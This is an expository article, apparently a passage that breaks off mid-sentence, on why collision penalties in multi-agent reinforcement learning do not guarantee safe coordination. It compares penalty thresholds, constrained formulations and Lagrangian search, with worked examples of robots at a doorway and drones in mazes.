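# Why Collision Penalties Do Not Guarantee Safe Coordination in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

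## Collision penalties and the meanings of a safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a drone or a program steering a simulated car, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that the designer has arranged to be high when the task goes well. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to increase the total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and the effect of each agent's action depends on what the others do at the same time.

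Designers often discourage collisions between agents with a collision penalty, which subtracts reward whenever agents collide and leaves the learning algorithm to find behaviour that avoids the loss. The penalty can make collisions rarer, but it does not by itself guarantee safe coordination, partly because of what the agents maximise and partly because people mean many different things by "safe".

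### What the agents maximise

An agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.9 in a test where four agents cross a five-by-five grid to reach a common goal. A penalty ten steps ahead then counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the learner compares policies by their expected return, an average over all the ways an episode can go. A policy can therefore have a high expected return even if some of its episodes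 end in a crash.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and the probabilities with which the current state and everyone's actions together lead to the next state. If all agents receive the same reward, the game is cooperative. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats this cooperative case and adds a complication that real robots always face: each agent sees only part of the state and has to act on the history of its own observations. The joint policy is then a product of separate policies,

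$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far and $a_i$ is its next action. No agent's choice can depend on what only another agent has seen.

Most current methods reduce this difficulty during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato describes as the most common arrangement, the learning algorithm may use information about all the agents to improve their policies, but each finished policy runs on its own agent's observations. Typically a "critic", a network that estimates how much return will follow, has access to all this information but is used only during training. The "actor", which picks the actions, does not have that access.

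Designers also have to decide whose reward a collision lowers. In the grid world of Dai and colleagues, every agent that shares a cell with another loses a fixed amount, except at the goal. The objective averages over the four agents, so a cell shared by two of them lowers it by half the nominal penalty. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) keeps the rewards separate: an agent that lands on an occupied node of the network receives −3, multiplied by a weight of 0.05. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines individual and shared rewards in its experiments on JaxNav, a simulator of wheeled robots, where each agent's reward is half its own and half the team's. Unlike a purely individual penalty, a shared one also falls on teammates who had nothing to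 do with the collision, but it gives them a reason to keep out of the way.

### The collision term in the reward

The simplest collision penalty is sparse, meaning that the agent receives a fixed negative number at any step with a collision and zero otherwise. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found this form in many studies of automated driving. They object that it penalizes a scrape at walking pace as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and that it scores a near miss the same as a drive with ample clearance. Some designers therefore let the penalty grow with the square of the impact speed. Others add a dense penalty, which applies before any contact. One version uses the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course. When this time falls below a chosen threshold,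 the agent receives a penalty that grows as the time shrinks. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend using a sparse and a dense term together.

Current work with drones follows that pattern. Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train drones to reach their goals through mazes without communicating, each with a laser range finder. Every drone earns reward for progress, for visiting new places and for arriving. Its safety terms are

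$$-\,w_1 \max(0, \tau_1 - d)\; -\; w_2 \max(0, \tau_2 - d)\; -\; p_{\text{col}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest thing the range finder detects and $\tau_1 > \tau_2$ are two warning distances. Beyond $\tau_1$ the drone pays nothing for proximity. Between the two distances the charge rises at the rate $w_1$ as the gap closes, and inside $\tau_2$ it rises at the steeper rate $w_1 + w_2$. The last term, $p_{\text{col}}$, is the sparse part and covers walls, moving obstacles and other drones. A separate team reward contains one more collision penalty, so a crash between two drones lowers the total through each drone's own terms and again through the team's.

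Su and Aouf supplement these terms with a gate on training, which advances to a harder maze only when the success rate is above one threshold and the collision rate is below another. They use the gate because a policy might otherwise reach a good success rate by flying dangerously. They describe the result as "concurrent guarantees" on task performance and flight safety, but the gate establishes only that the measured collision rate fell below a ceiling in the mazes where they measured it. In explaining why the gate is needed, they also concede that a policy can score well on a penalised reward and still crash too often.

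A collision penalty is attractive in practice because it needs no model of how the robots move, only a way to detect collisions in the simulator, and it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The dense version also gives the learner feedback on how to improve before a collision occurs. The designer can refine the penalty freely. For example, *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) penalizes the moment two factory robots first touch more than each further moment of contact, on the grounds that preventing a collision matters more than recovering from one.

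The size of the collision penalty, though, is a guess. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the number has little meaning except relative to the other rewards, and they give an example from earlier work in which the balance is wrong. A stationary obstacle blocks a car's lane, and the car loses a little reward for every moment it stands still. Suppose that loss is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting forever then loses a total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If the penalty for a crash is 5 and the crash ends the episode, the best policy is to drive into the obstacle. A larger penalty fixes this example, but designers cannot always raise it. The network study used small weights because larger ones made training unstable. *GAMBIT* (2026), a method for planning the paths of many robots, leaves the collision penalty out of the reward on the grounds that it can dilute the signal that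 leads robots to their goals.

### Why a collision penalty has to change the best policy

Not every extra reward alters what the agents should do. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, speeds up learning and leaves the best policy as it was. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds to each step's reward the term

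$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. Over an episode of $T$ steps the discounted terms cancel in pairs, and only $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. With a potential of zero at the end of the episode, the whole addition comes to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agents started and not on anything they did. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. In a Markov game this holds for each agent's return separately, and a joint policy from which no agent could profit by departing alone keeps that property.

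Rewards for getting closer to a target nearly take this form. In Dai and colleagues' second test environment, where predators chase prey, each agent receives a reward equal to half the distance it has closed to the nearest prey, which is a potential difference without the discount factor.

A collision penalty is meant to change which policy has the highest expected return. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway, and the team loses 1 reward per step and gains 10 when both get through. If both drive straight on, they need five steps and collide in one run out of ten. If one waits, they need eight steps and never collide. Without a penalty or discounting, driving on has an expected return of 5 and waiting has a return of 2. With a penalty of $c$ per collision, the expected return for driving on falls to $5 - 0.1c$, so waiting becomes the better policy only when $c$ exceeds 30. At $c =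 20$, twice the reward for finishing the task, driving on is still better, with an expected return of 3, even though the robots collide in one run out of ten.

Potential-based shaping could not have had this effect at any size. If the state in which the robots touch has a potential of $-c$ and every other state has a potential of zero, the robots lose $c$ when they touch and regain it when they part. If the episode ends at the crash, the final potential must be zero, so there is no penalty. A collision penalty can deter collisions only because the agents do not get it back, which is also why its size determines which policy is best. Su and Aouf's dense penalties share this property, so they can make a long detour better than a short path even when neither leads to a crash.

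### Four meanings of "safe"

Let $C$ be the number of collisions in an episode, and let the cost $c_t$ be 1 if a collision occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Safety claims in this field have four levels of strength.

| Meaning of "safe" | Formal statement | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Few collisions on average | The mean of $C$ over the test episodes is low | Any number of collisions in a given episode |
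| Expected cost within a budget | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le b$ | Single collisions, so long as the average stays within $b$ |
| Collision probability below a bound | $\Pr(C \ge 1) \le \delta$ | A collision, or many, in a fraction $\delta$ of episodes |
| No collision in any run | $C = 0$ in every run that the model allows | Collisions where the world departs from the model |

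The meaning of a low average collision count depends on what the experimenters counted. Abdalwhab and colleagues report 1.69 collisions per episode for their best method, against 2.06 for the standard algorithm they started from. They count every overlap between the safety circles drawn around robots and obstacles, whether or not anything touches, and they count an overlap between two robots twice, so the figure overstates physical contact. It is good evidence that one method does better than another, but it does not limit how many collisions can occur in the next episode.

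A collision budget limits the expected number of collisions. Without discounting, it also bounds the probability of a collision, because the chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the expected number. A budget of 0.01 collisions per episode therefore means that at most 1% of episodes contain a collision. This bound on the probability no longer holds when collisions are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts as only 0.049, so a policy that is certain to collide once, at that step, satisfies a budget of 0.05. Bounding the probability of a collision also does not limit how many collisions happen in the episodes that have them.

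Even a small risk of collision adds up over many episodes. Robots that collide in 1 per cent of episodes have a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision in a hundred independent episodes. Some engineers therefore want the strongest meaning of a safety guarantee, no collision in any run, which is the one that testing alone cannot establish. In the harder of two simulated factory layouts, Abdalwhab and colleagues saw no collisions in thirty runs, ten at each of three command rates above the one used in training. A policy that collides in one run out of twenty would still produce thirty clean runs about 21 per cent of the time. Ruling out every collision requires an argument about all possible runs, which rests on a model of how the robots move and what they can sense.

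Each of the four statements can also apply either during training or after it. A sparse penalty gives no protection during training, because the learner discovers the penalty by colliding. These collisions do no harm in simulation. The factory robots learned in 256 simulated arenas running in parallel, and early on the method that ended up safest collided more often than the other methods. Only the finished policy ran on two physical robots. In training, the robots drew their actions at random around a preferred value in order to explore, while in evaluation they used the preferred value itself, so the policy evaluated was slightly different from the one used in training. If agents have to learn on real hardware or keep learning after deployment, collisions during training are part of the safety problem.

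Three views of how to obtain safety follow from this, and they aim at different rows of the table. The first is that a well-chosen penalty is enough, which researchers more often assume in practice than argue for. Dai and colleagues call their penalty a "soft safety constraint" and rely on nothing else to keep the agents apart, and Abouelazm and colleagues, despite their criticism, seek the remedy in a better reward. This approach aims at a low collision rate on average. The second view is that safety should be a constraint, separate from the reward. In the 2023 formulation of Gu and colleagues, which Amato describes, each agent maximises the shared return while keeping its own expected cost below a threshold. This approach aims at staying within the budget, and Amato points out that individual violations remain possible. The third view places safety outside the learner, in a component that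 replaces unsafe actions before the agents carry them out. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues built such shields for several agents in 2021, and *GAMBIT* likewise prevents collisions algorithmically as the robots move. Proponents of this view aim at no collisions in any run, during or after training, provided that the model behind the shield is correct.

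## The case for penalties alone

Defenders of using penalties alone argue that, for a task with bounded rewards, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid the unsafe states whenever avoiding them is possible. If an agent crashes to take a shorter route, they conclude that the penalty was too small. Engineers mostly choose the size of a collision penalty by trial, but on this view they can work out how large it has to be.

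Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) make the broadest argument for using reward alone in *ROSARL*. They argue that designing the cost for a constrained method can be as hard as designing the reward, and that commonly used cost limits are so generous that agents still reach unsafe states unacceptably often. They would rather improve the reward, and they cite Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reward hypothesis that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) adds the practical point that many algorithms already exist for unconstrained problems.

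### How large the penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty for one agent whose actions have fully predictable results. The engineer marks certain states as violations, such as a car touching a pedestrian. Other states are irrecoverable, meaning that every sequence of actions from them ends in a violation, as when the car is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop. The paper counts both kinds of state as unsafe and all others as safe, and it calls an action unsafe if it leads to an unsafe state. Its main assumption is that a violation follows within $H$ steps of an unsafe action, whatever the agent does next. For a car, $H$ is roughly the number of steps it needs to brake to a standstill.

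Rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An agent that enters a violating state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. After an unsafe action, the best possible outcome is the highest reward for $H$ steps followed by $-C$ for ever, which gives a return of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action the agent can remain safe for ever. Even if it receives the lowest reward at every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is therefore better whenever the first quantity is smaller than the second, and solving for $C$ gives

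$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With a penalty above this threshold, an optimal policy takes a safe action in every state that offers one. (Thomas and colleagues start counting $H$ at the irrecoverable state, one step after the action, so on their definition the exponent should be $H+1$. The difference is small.)

Most designers subtract a penalty once and end the episode. The single penalty equivalent to $-C$ at every later step is $C/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the thresholds are:

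| Steps from unsafe action to violation ($H$) | Threshold for $C$, per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

A robot that makes ten decisions a second and needs five seconds to stop has an $H$ of 50. The penalty it needs is less than 100, which is the return from earning the top reward forever. The penalty needed grows exponentially with $H$ because discounting shrinks penalties that come later.

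The formula also gives the penalty needed in the earlier example of the stalled car, where a crash penalty of 5 was too small. Rewards in that example range from −1 to 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the crash comes one step after the decision, the threshold is 1.11 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 11.1. Discounted by one step, that penalty is worth 10, the same as the loss from waiting forever.

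Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. It learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates ten steps ahead from states the robot has visited, and recomputes $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, three that had to run without falling over and one that had to run without touching the ground with its head. Compared with methods that learn no model, including several that constrain risk, it achieved similar or better returns with far fewer violations. Because those methods don't look ahead, comparing the algorithm with a version of itself at $C = 0$ better isolates the effect of the penalty. The penalty reduced violations in that comparison too, and larger fixed values of $C$ reduced them further but slowed the growth of reward.

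The robots still committed violations while they learned. Thomas and colleagues prove a version of their result for an imperfect model, provided that the model's set of predicted next states always contains the true one and the agent plans for the worst of them. But planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore, so they averaged over the predictions in their experiments, and the theorem does not cover that method.

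### Why a penalty above the threshold costs nothing at the optimum

A designer who does not know $H$ might choose a very large penalty to be sure it is large enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not make an optimal policy overly cautious. The argument relies on the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure for all time. A car heading for a wall ten metres away is inside the kernel at walking pace but not at motorway speed.

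Suppose that failure costs a single penalty $p$, and that an agent outside the kernel always fails within some fixed time $T_f$. Every path that starts outside the kernel then includes the penalty, so raising $p$ lowers the value of all those states without limit. From inside the kernel the agent can always choose a path that never fails, and the return on such a path does not contain $p$ at all. At some finite size of $p$ the most attractive state outside becomes worse than the least attractive state inside, and no optimal policy leaves the kernel. In continuous time, with rewards at time $t$ discounted by $e^{-t/\tau}$, the threshold is

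$$p^{*} = \left(R\tau - V_{\min}\right)e^{T_f/\tau} - R\tau,$$

where $R$ is the highest reward rate available outside the kernel and $V_{\min}$ is the return of the best safe policy from the worst starting point inside it.

When the penalty is above $p^*$, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the problem with a strict ban on failure. Every optimal policy is safe and performs the original task as well as any safe policy can. Increasing the penalty further changes nothing inside the kernel. *MOPA*, another method for safe learning, relies on a related equivalence between a constrained problem and one that terminates early when the agent gets into danger.

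Massiani and colleagues consider a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per unit of time as it falls, until it hits the floor and breaks. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discounting time $\tau$ of 1, the required penalty is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five.

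The required penalty depends as much on the rest of the reward as on the time to failure. In a second example, a satellite has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only task reward is 1 for being at the target orbit in equilibrium, any penalty above zero is enough. Massiani and colleagues then rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed. This also rewarded states from which it could no longer avoid failure, and the required penalty rose to 111. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use, even where the satellite was still safe, led to a required penalty of 136. Designers add reward terms like these to make learning easier, and each one can raise the required penalty.

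Massiani and colleagues draw a practical rule from the exponential term, which is that if one doomed state leads to another, the earlier one should be penalised. A drone should therefore be penalised when it can no longer stop before a wall, not when it hits the wall. The proximity penalties that Su and Aouf use partly do this. But they also penalise drones that could still stop, and negative rewards inside the viability kernel can raise the threshold again.

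### Learning the penalty from experience

Both results concern worlds without chance. Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow random outcomes and change the definition of safety accordingly. In their setting an episode ends in one of several final states, some of them unsafe, and a safe policy is one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as it can be from every state. They propose giving the agent, on reaching an unsafe final state, the reward

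$$\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{R_{\text{MIN}},\; (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\frac{D}{C}\right\},$$

which they call the Minmax penalty. $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability $C$ (no relation to the $C$ of Thomas and colleagues) measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies one finds the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and $C$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. The penalty has to be larger when episodes can last longer, since there is then more reward to set against it, and when the agent's choices make less difference to the risk.

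Their example is a chain of four states. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step and tries to get from $s_0$ through $s_2$ to the goal $s_3$, while the unsafe state $s_1$ is next to the start. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $1-p$ and to $s_1$ with probability $p$. Action $a_2$ swaps these probabilities. From $s_2$, either action takes the agent to the goal with probability $1-p$ and otherwise leaves it in $s_2$. When $p = 0$, the agent can reach the goal in two steps, for a total reward of −2. If the reward for entering $s_1$ is only the usual −1, the best policy goes straight there, which ends the episode. The reward for $s_1$ must be below −2 to prevent this, and the formula gives exactly this threshold, since $D = 2$ and $C = 1$.

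In the 2023 paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues claimed that the formula is exact in general, meaning that the optimal policy is safe with any lower reward for unsafe states and unsafe with any higher one. The claim about higher rewards is false in their own example when outcomes are random. At $p = 0.25$, $D$ is still 2 and $C$ falls to 0.5, so the formula gives −4. If $R$ is the reward for entering $s_1$, the expected return is $0.25R - 1.75$ for $a_1$ and $0.75R - 0.58$ for $a_2$. The safer action, $a_1$, is better when $R$ is below −2.33, so a reward of −3 produces the safe policy even though it is too high according to the theorem.

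The overshoot can be much larger. If one controller steers both robots at the doorway from the previous section, and a crash ends the run on the fifth step, driving on has an expected return of $4.1 + 0.1R$ and waiting has a return of 2. A penalty just above 21 therefore makes waiting the better policy, but the formula gives 800. The definition of $C$ also fails when two different policies are equally safe, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, because $C$ is then zero and the formula is undefined. The definition works only if it excludes pairs of equally safe policies.

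Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) withdrew the claim of exactness in *ROSARL*, now a conference poster. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's rewards, and they use $D$ and $C$ only to bound it from below and above. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do so efficiently in every case. They still answer "Yes!" to the question of whether a scalar reward is enough to solve tasks safely.

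In practice, the agent records the highest and lowest values that its value function has assigned to the states it has visited, and uses the difference as the penalty instead of computing the formula. This amounts to setting $C$ to 1, which is right for a predictable environment. In an environment with randomness, accidents lower the value estimates, which widens the gap and raises the penalty. Because the agent keeps the extremes, the penalty can only grow. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents this rule as its main contribution. Its abstract supports the rule with experiments and the fact that it adds no new setting to tune, and does not mention an optimal penalty.

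The 2023 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal between hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made one task harder by ending the episode at any collision. They compared four methods: TRPO, a standard learning algorithm; TRPO with the learned penalty; TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight on the collision cost that training adjusts; and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The last two are constrained methods, and their permitted collision cost was set to zero. Over ten runs each, unmodified TRPO and both constrained methods earned high returns but still collided at a relatively high rate. The learned penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns. The paper shows these rates only in plots.

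This is good evidence that a penalty whose size is set by a rule can outperform constrained methods as they are used in practice. Massiani and colleagues also cite an independent benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints on Safety Gym tasks and outperformed CPO. But the modified task favours the penalty. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues restored the original rules, under which the episode continues after a robot hits a hazard, the penalised agent still had fewer violations than its rivals but struggled to earn reward while avoiding the hazards. In that version the agent is penalised again at every step it spends in a hazard, and the theory no longer applies.

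### What the theorems assume

All three results concern a single decision-maker. They would apply to a central controller that sees and commands every robot, since the whole team is then one agent with a large set of actions. But they would not cover robots that learn and act separately, because each robot's outcomes depend on the other robots' policies.

The designer must also be able to say which states are violations, which is easy for collisions in a simulator. The theorems do not require anyone to identify the irrecoverable states, an advantage over methods that do, because identifying them would take knowledge of the dynamics. However, the theorems treat all violations alike, so the complaint of Abouelazm and colleagues about scrapes and serious crashes applies here as well. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest scaling the penalty by severity in future work.

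A more demanding condition is that the policy be optimal. At a penalty exactly on the threshold of Thomas and colleagues, an unsafe action can be as good as a safe one, so a slightly suboptimal policy may crash every time. A larger penalty leaves a margin. With $H = 50$, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single penalty of 165 instead of 65, an unsafe action lowers expected return by at least 60. Yet a policy only 1 point below the optimum, when the best return may be near 100, can still take an unsafe first action in about 1.7 per cent of episodes. Raising the penalty further would reduce this risk, but very large penalties make learning slower and less stable. Massiani and colleagues' proof also requires the values inside the viability kernel to be independent of those outside, whereas adjusting a neural network's estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for others.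 They leave open whether any finite penalty ensures safety when a network represents the policy.

Finally, the agent needs enough control over what happens. Massiani and colleagues start the agent inside the viability kernel, which must not be empty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' bound grows without limit as controllability approaches zero.

### When some collisions are unavoidable

This last condition often fails when several robots are moving, since a robot that does everything right may still be hit. The lemma of Thomas and colleagues then applies only in states where a safe action still exists. In an irrecoverable state, a penalised agent will usually delay the collision as long as it can, even if an earlier collision would be gentler, because discounting makes later penalties count for less.

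Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics. They call an action acceptable if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of a violation below $p$, and they assume that any other action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula yields a sufficient penalty only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, but they state that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so no penalty meets the condition. The extension can work if there is a wide gap in risk between harmless and dangerous actions. If acceptable actions carry a risk of at most 1 per cent and all others carry a risk of at least 50 per cent within 50 steps, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.4 per step with the rewards and discount factor used above. There is no such gap when risk varies continuously, as it does when a robot chooses how closely to pass another.

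Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to carry over to random disturbances if the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does. If it cannot, they recommend limiting the risk instead, and they use a small example to show why a penalty does this poorly. An agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a reward and ends in failure. The best policy within the permitted risk takes the risky action one time in ten. With a penalty, the optimal policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is optimal, including the policy that always fails, so no penalty singles out the policy that the designer wants.

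Only the result of Nangue Tasse and colleagues directly covers environments where some collisions are unavoidable. It guarantees the lowest achievable probability of failure, but that probability may be high. In the chain walk with $p = 0.25$, the safe policy ends in the unsafe state a quarter of the time. In their grid world with lava, where a random move sometimes replaces the agent's chosen one, the agent learned larger penalties and longer routes as the dynamics became more random, but its failure rate still rose.

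A penalty that large also gives safety strict priority over the task. An agent will take a route ten times as long to lower its risk from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, who study planning in environments with unavoidable dead ends, find both strict priority and a smaller failure penalty unsatisfactory. Under strict priority, route length does not matter until the agent has maximised its chance of success. A smaller penalty allows a compromise, but the operator can adjust the balance between safety and efficiency only indirectly, by trying different values.

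## The case for constraints

Those who favour constraints want the operator to state an acceptable collision rate directly, instead of trying different penalties until the rate looks acceptable. The learning algorithm would then find whatever weight on collisions achieves that rate.

### A limit in place of a price

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It takes collisions out of the reward and counts them in a separate cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, usually discounted in the same way, the problem is

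$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget.

With several agents, the designer also has to decide whose budget a collision counts against. Gu and colleagues use a shared reward and a separate limit for each agent. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) studies the opposite arrangement, with individual rewards and shared limits. Its example is a group of buildings that each minimise their own energy costs, while their combined demand must not upset the network's voltage. The choice affects how many collisions a given limit allows. If ten robots each have a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode, and a collision between two robots counts against both, the fleet may have 0.05 such collisions per episode. A fleet budget of 0.01 is stricter, but a single robot may use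 all of it.

The main argument for this formulation is that people know what collision rate they can tolerate but don't know what penalty produces it. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that no simple relation connects a weight to the resulting behaviour, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. In the doorway example, waiting became the better policy at a penalty of 30, which is the three extra steps divided by the one-in-ten chance of a collision. If waiting took six extra steps, that penalty would be 60, but a limit of one collision per hundred runs would stay the same. Nangue Tasse and colleagues complain that commonly used limits are too generous, which is a reason to choose a smaller $d$ but also shows that people do not always choose $d$ well.

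### Searching for the penalty

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to combine the two quantities in a Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm holds $\lambda$ fixed for a while and improves the policy on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. It then runs the policy, measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

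$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)).$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast $\lambda$ moves, and the maximum with zero keeps $\lambda$ from going negative, which would reward the agents for colliding. Suppose the budget $d$ is 0.01, $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda$ starts at 1. A measured cost of 0.05 exceeds the budget by 0.04, so $\lambda$ rises by 2 to 3. After more training the cost is 0.03 and $\lambda$ rises to 4. Once the cost equals the budget of 0.01, $\lambda$ stays at 4.

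The multiplier is therefore a collision penalty that the algorithm finds by search. With $\lambda = 4$ the agents lose 4 per collision, and a fixed penalty of 4 would give them the same incentives, since the remaining term $\lambda d$ does not depend on what they do. The advantage of the search is that its stopping rule is tied to the collision rate. It also adapts when the task changes. If the designer doubles all the task rewards, the multiplier can double too, whereas a fixed penalty would become half as large relative to those rewards.

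Each update of $\lambda$ during the search changes the reward, so the critic's estimates of future return go out of date. The penalised value is the task value minus $\lambda$ times the expected cost, so Tabas and colleagues use a critic that learns the task value and the expected cost separately and can recombine them as soon as $\lambda$ changes. In their simulations, this sped up convergence to a safe joint policy.

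The search may also fail to settle on one policy. At the doorway, with one controller for both robots and the same $d$ and $\alpha$, the best policy below $\lambda = 30$ is to drive on, which causes 0.1 collisions per run on average and raises $\lambda$ by 4.5 per round. Above 30 the best policy is to wait, which causes no collisions and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.5 per round. The multiplier therefore hovers around 30, with nine rounds of waiting for each round of driving on. The average collision rate over those rounds is exactly 0.01, but the policy in place when training stops either collides in a tenth of its runs or never collides. Only a random mixture of the two policies uses the whole budget, as in Massiani and colleagues' example of the risky action. Here that means driving on in one run out of ten, which gives an expected return of 2.3.

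### Why the search can work for one controller

Paternain and colleagues ask whether searching over weights can do worse than solving the constrained problem directly. For a given $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches. For a policy within the budget, the Lagrangian is at least the policy's return, because the subtracted term is zero or negative, so $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best constrained return $P^*$. The lowest value of $D(\lambda)$ over all multipliers is the tightest upper bound on $P^*$ that the search can find, and its distance from $P^*$ is the duality gap. In many optimisation problems this gap is positive.

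Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for a single decision-maker with bounded rewards and costs if some policy's cost is strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state-action pair. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies and any mixing proportion, there is a third policy with the mixed shares, so its return and cost are mixed in the same proportion. The best achievable return, plotted against the budget, is therefore a curve that never bends upwards. A straight line can touch this curve from above at the given budget, and its slope is the multiplier.

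At the doorway, $D(\lambda)$ is $5 - 0.09\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 30$ and $2 + 0.01\lambda$ beyond it. Its minimum is 2.3, which equals the return of the random mixture, so there is no gap. Without the mixture, the best policy within the budget would be to wait, with a return of 2.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can approximate any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the occupation measure shifts by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 can therefore shift it by up to 0.1. The shift approaches zero as the network becomes more accurate.

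The theorem supports penalties as much as constraints. Paternain and colleagues note that weights and budgets produce the same set of trade-offs, so a single controller can achieve anything with the right penalty weight that it could with a constraint, provided it can mix policies that tie. The practical dispute is over how to find that weight. The equivalence also requires a controller that can randomise over joint actions, and it may fail when each agent randomises independently.

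### Updating the agents in turn

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), by Gu, Kuba and colleagues, introduced MACPO, a method designed specifically for teams. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it was the first safe multi-agent algorithm that needs no model of the environment. With more than one agent, policy updates that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose two robots are creeping towards a crossing, and either could safely speed up if the other kept creeping. If both update their policies at once, each assuming the other will not change, both speed up and may collide. To address this, MACPO updates one agent at a time and computes each update using the new policies of the agents already updated.

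*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out the problem that agent $i$ solves on its turn. If $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters of its policy network, the problem is

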